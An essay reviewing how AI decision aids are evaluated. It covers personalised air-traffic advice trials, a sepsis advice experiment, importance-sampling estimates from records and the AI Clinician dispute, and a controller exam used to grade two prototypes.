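MAHALO, the European project that followed MUFASA, compared advice in each controller's own style with two alternatives. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers. The analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict.

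The group advice came from a network trained on 720 recorded solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden. The optimised advice came from an existing conflict-resolution algorithm, tuned by reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart with little extra distance. The researchers had also planned to train a network for each controller but had too little data, so they built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's repeated solutions. The trials therefore show how controllers respond to advice in their own style, but they don't test how well a trained network would reproduce that style.

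The table shows which advice the controllers agreed with most and how far the final separation was from the advice's target.

| Conflict | Highest agreement | Change, personal advice | Change, group advice | Change, optimised advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | 1.62 miles | 1.52 miles | 0.54 miles |
| Italy, B | Depended on how much the display explained | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
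| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | 0.70 miles | 1.45 miles | 2.02 miles |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Smaller | Smaller | Largest |

The contradictions probably arose because the optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scenario, called for a turn of about 15 degrees, and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles. In Sweden it came at about 90 seconds or later and aimed for about 10.5 miles. Controllers generally responded better when the target separation was close to the margin they preferred. Displays that explained more did not raise acceptance overall, perhaps because they made it easier for controllers to see when the advice used a different margin from their own.

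Other effects were limited. Swedish controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice in conflict A. Among the Italian controllers in conflict B, reported workload rose as the advice moved away from the controller's own style, but no two kinds of advice differed significantly. The Italian controllers could accept or change advice but had no button to reject it outright, so their acceptance figures are not comparable with the Swedish ones.

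None of the seven measures assessed whether the final solutions were safer or caused less delay. The changes in separation show how closely controllers followed the advice, but following it is good only if the advice was good. Controllers can also agree with advice without following it closely. In Swedish conflict A, they rated the optimised advice highly but tended to change it the most.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew guidelines from the project in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They recommend personalised advice because controllers accept it more readily, but they warn that mimicking an individual could make the traffic system less efficient. They therefore say designers should also test such advice against performance targets and should not make imitation the only goal. This seems right, especially because MUFASA's controllers rejected about a quarter of their own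 earlier solutions.

### Measuring acceptance and quality together

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, an experiment in which 228 American critical care physicians treated difficult sepsis cases on paper. The model looked up similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, so it was not a clone of the physicians who had treated them. Five experts, who did not see the model's advice, had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

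Physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of cases without advice and in 56.3% when they saw a single recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians who saw a recommendation clearly did better than if they had always followed it, which would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of cases.

The share of physicians choosing the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, but the rise was not significantly larger when the advice was good. Adapting the advice seems to have helped. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the recommended amount of fluid and changing the drug. A test that counted only acceptances would have recorded these good decisions as rejections.

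### Estimating outcomes from old records

A designer may want to know how a new policy would have performed on past cases before anyone uses it. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to cases in which the operators happened to act as the new policy would. Let μ(a | s) be the probability that operators took action a in state s. Case i then gets the weight

Wᵢ = product over all its decisions of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

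and the estimate for the new policy is

Σ Wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

where Gᵢ is the recorded outcome. Suppose clinicians gave a drug to 20% of comparable patients and the new policy would give it to all of them. In a case with one decision, each treated patient counts five times and the others don't count at all. This works if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome. If clinicians never gave the drug, no patient has any weight and the records contain no evidence about it.

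Long sequences of decisions cause the same problem even when each action is fairly common. Suppose a policy always picks one action and matches 80% of the recorded decisions, independently of one another. Over 14 decisions, it matches the whole sequence in only 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4% of cases, or about 22 patients in 500. Researchers measure the loss of information with the effective sample size:

(Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²

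The effective sample size is 500 if 500 patients have equal weight and close to 1 if a single patient has nearly all the weight. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients, with an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

The effective sample size can be smaller still. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested several policies on the records of 500 patients. Their own policy, in which a language model proposes treatments and a second network picks among them, had an effective sample size of 1.9. A network trained only to copy the clinicians had one of just 2.46, because small differences between its probabilities and those estimated for the clinicians multiplied over each stay.

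In this test, survival counted as +1 and death as −1. The main method, which uses the weighted records to correct a network's outcome predictions, gave the clone a score of −0.48, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.90 that covers most of the possible range. Another policy scored 1.14, which no real policy could achieve.

Using the predictions alone gave the clone 0.58, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.60. This interval is far narrower, but it doesn't account for the chance that the network is wrong about treatments it has rarely seen. Pei and colleagues estimate that their policy beats the clinicians by 0.21, and they acknowledge that this is a result under their chosen test, not a measured effect on mortality.

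The probabilities μ are also estimates. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that the results depend strongly on how accurate these probabilities are, and that neural networks can get them badly wrong. If the estimate is half the true value at each of ten decisions, the patient's weight is 1,024 times too large.

Rare actions cause further problems when a designer uses the records to choose a policy as well as to test it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) raises the concern that such a policy may recommend dangerous treatments for very ill patients. The usual treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while a rare one can look excellent by luck. Suppose every treatment gives a 60% chance of survival, and ten rare ones were each given to five patients. There is about a 98% chance that at least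 one of the ten shows a survival rate of 80% or more. A program that looks for the best result will therefore nearly always select a rare treatment, even though none is better.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known argument about this kind of evidence concerns a system that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system used intensive-care records to learn doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It sorted patients into 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The researchers thought current practice probably harmed some patients, so they trained the system to maximise survival rather than to copy clinicians.

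They reported that its policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's choices. This could happen even if the doses made no difference, for example if clinicians' doses matched the system's more often when a patient was doing well.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model. They attributed this to the weighting. When a very ill patient died despite good treatment, the death counted against the clinicians but hardly counted against a policy that would have acted differently. A policy could therefore score well by departing from the clinicians' decisions in the hardest cases.

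Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the score for giving no drugs uses only patients who received none, and these are the healthiest. This explains the strange result, but it also means the method can rank a dangerous policy above doctors because of which patients it counts. They added that their own policy could not have benefited in the same way, since it gave higher doses of vasopressors on average than clinicians did. That answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the patients weighted most heavily were typical.

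They had also excluded actions that clinicians almost never took. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That threshold is still low, because at a 5% match rate only one patient in 8,000 would match three decisions in a row. They also simulated patients under the clinicians' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This supports the model's predictions for the clinicians' policy, but the dispute is about its predictions for policies that depart from it.

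Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this version used different patients and a different model, and that one patient is weak evidence. I think the objection is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the weighting. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that where two policies differ, "little inference can be drawn", and described their work as a proof of concept that needed testing with patients before use.

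The later experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues shows how an average from records can mislead. Using importance sampling on 6,928 past patients, they estimated that their model's policy was 2.97 points better than the clinicians'. Among patients with widely differing treatment options, the estimate was 1.43 points worse, though the interval ran from −4.21 to 1.83. The expert panel also rated the unaided physicians above the model on the difficult cases.

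Air traffic records would be even harder to use in this way. A policy that matches 97% of instructions would match all 100 instructions in a session only about 5% of the time. And losses of separation are so rare that most sessions would have the same outcome.

### The trainee controllers' exam

A simulator avoids the weighting problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as good control. For this, Carvell and colleagues used the NATS examination for new controllers, which follows requirements set by the British aviation regulator. The five-month basic course includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector. Developers can run these as often as they like, but the exam exercises are held back.

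The procedure has four steps:

1. The system controls traffic in three exam exercises of 30 minutes each.
2. An instructor watches each run and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale.
3. The instructor writes a report with evidence for each grade.
4. A certified assessor reviews all the reports and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The system has to be satisfactory in all of them to pass.

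To check whether the grades were reliable, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by machines. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, well above chance but short of the 1 that identical rankings would give. The instructors were as consistent when scoring machines as when scoring people.

Carvell and colleagues call their rule-based prototype Hawk and their trajectory-searching one Falcon.

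| System and test date | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

When grading safety, the instructors caught problems that counting losses of separation would have missed. Hawk never lost separation in the August test, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, where the aircraft stayed apart without a plan that guaranteed it. Three runs without a loss are also weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a loss in as many as 63% of runs.

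After the assessor criticised Hawk's short-term plans in the written reports, the developers changed Hawk to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. The August test appears to have used the same three exercises, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

The exam may penalize a safe but unusual solution, as the agreement rate does, though less strictly. Hawk earned higher grades for controlling than Falcon in January, partly because its solutions resembled the techniques that instructors teach. A clone of good controllers would probably benefit in the same way. Instructors may also overlook a habit they share with the controllers in the training records.

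Neither prototype is a clone, so the results don't show how a clone would perform. The exam covers basic training, well short of a full licence, and leaves out radio communication and human factors such as recovering from mistakes. Agreements with neighbouring sectors are already in the simulator when a run begins. A clone could therefore pass the exam and still fail at work when a neighbouring controller phones to change an agreement.
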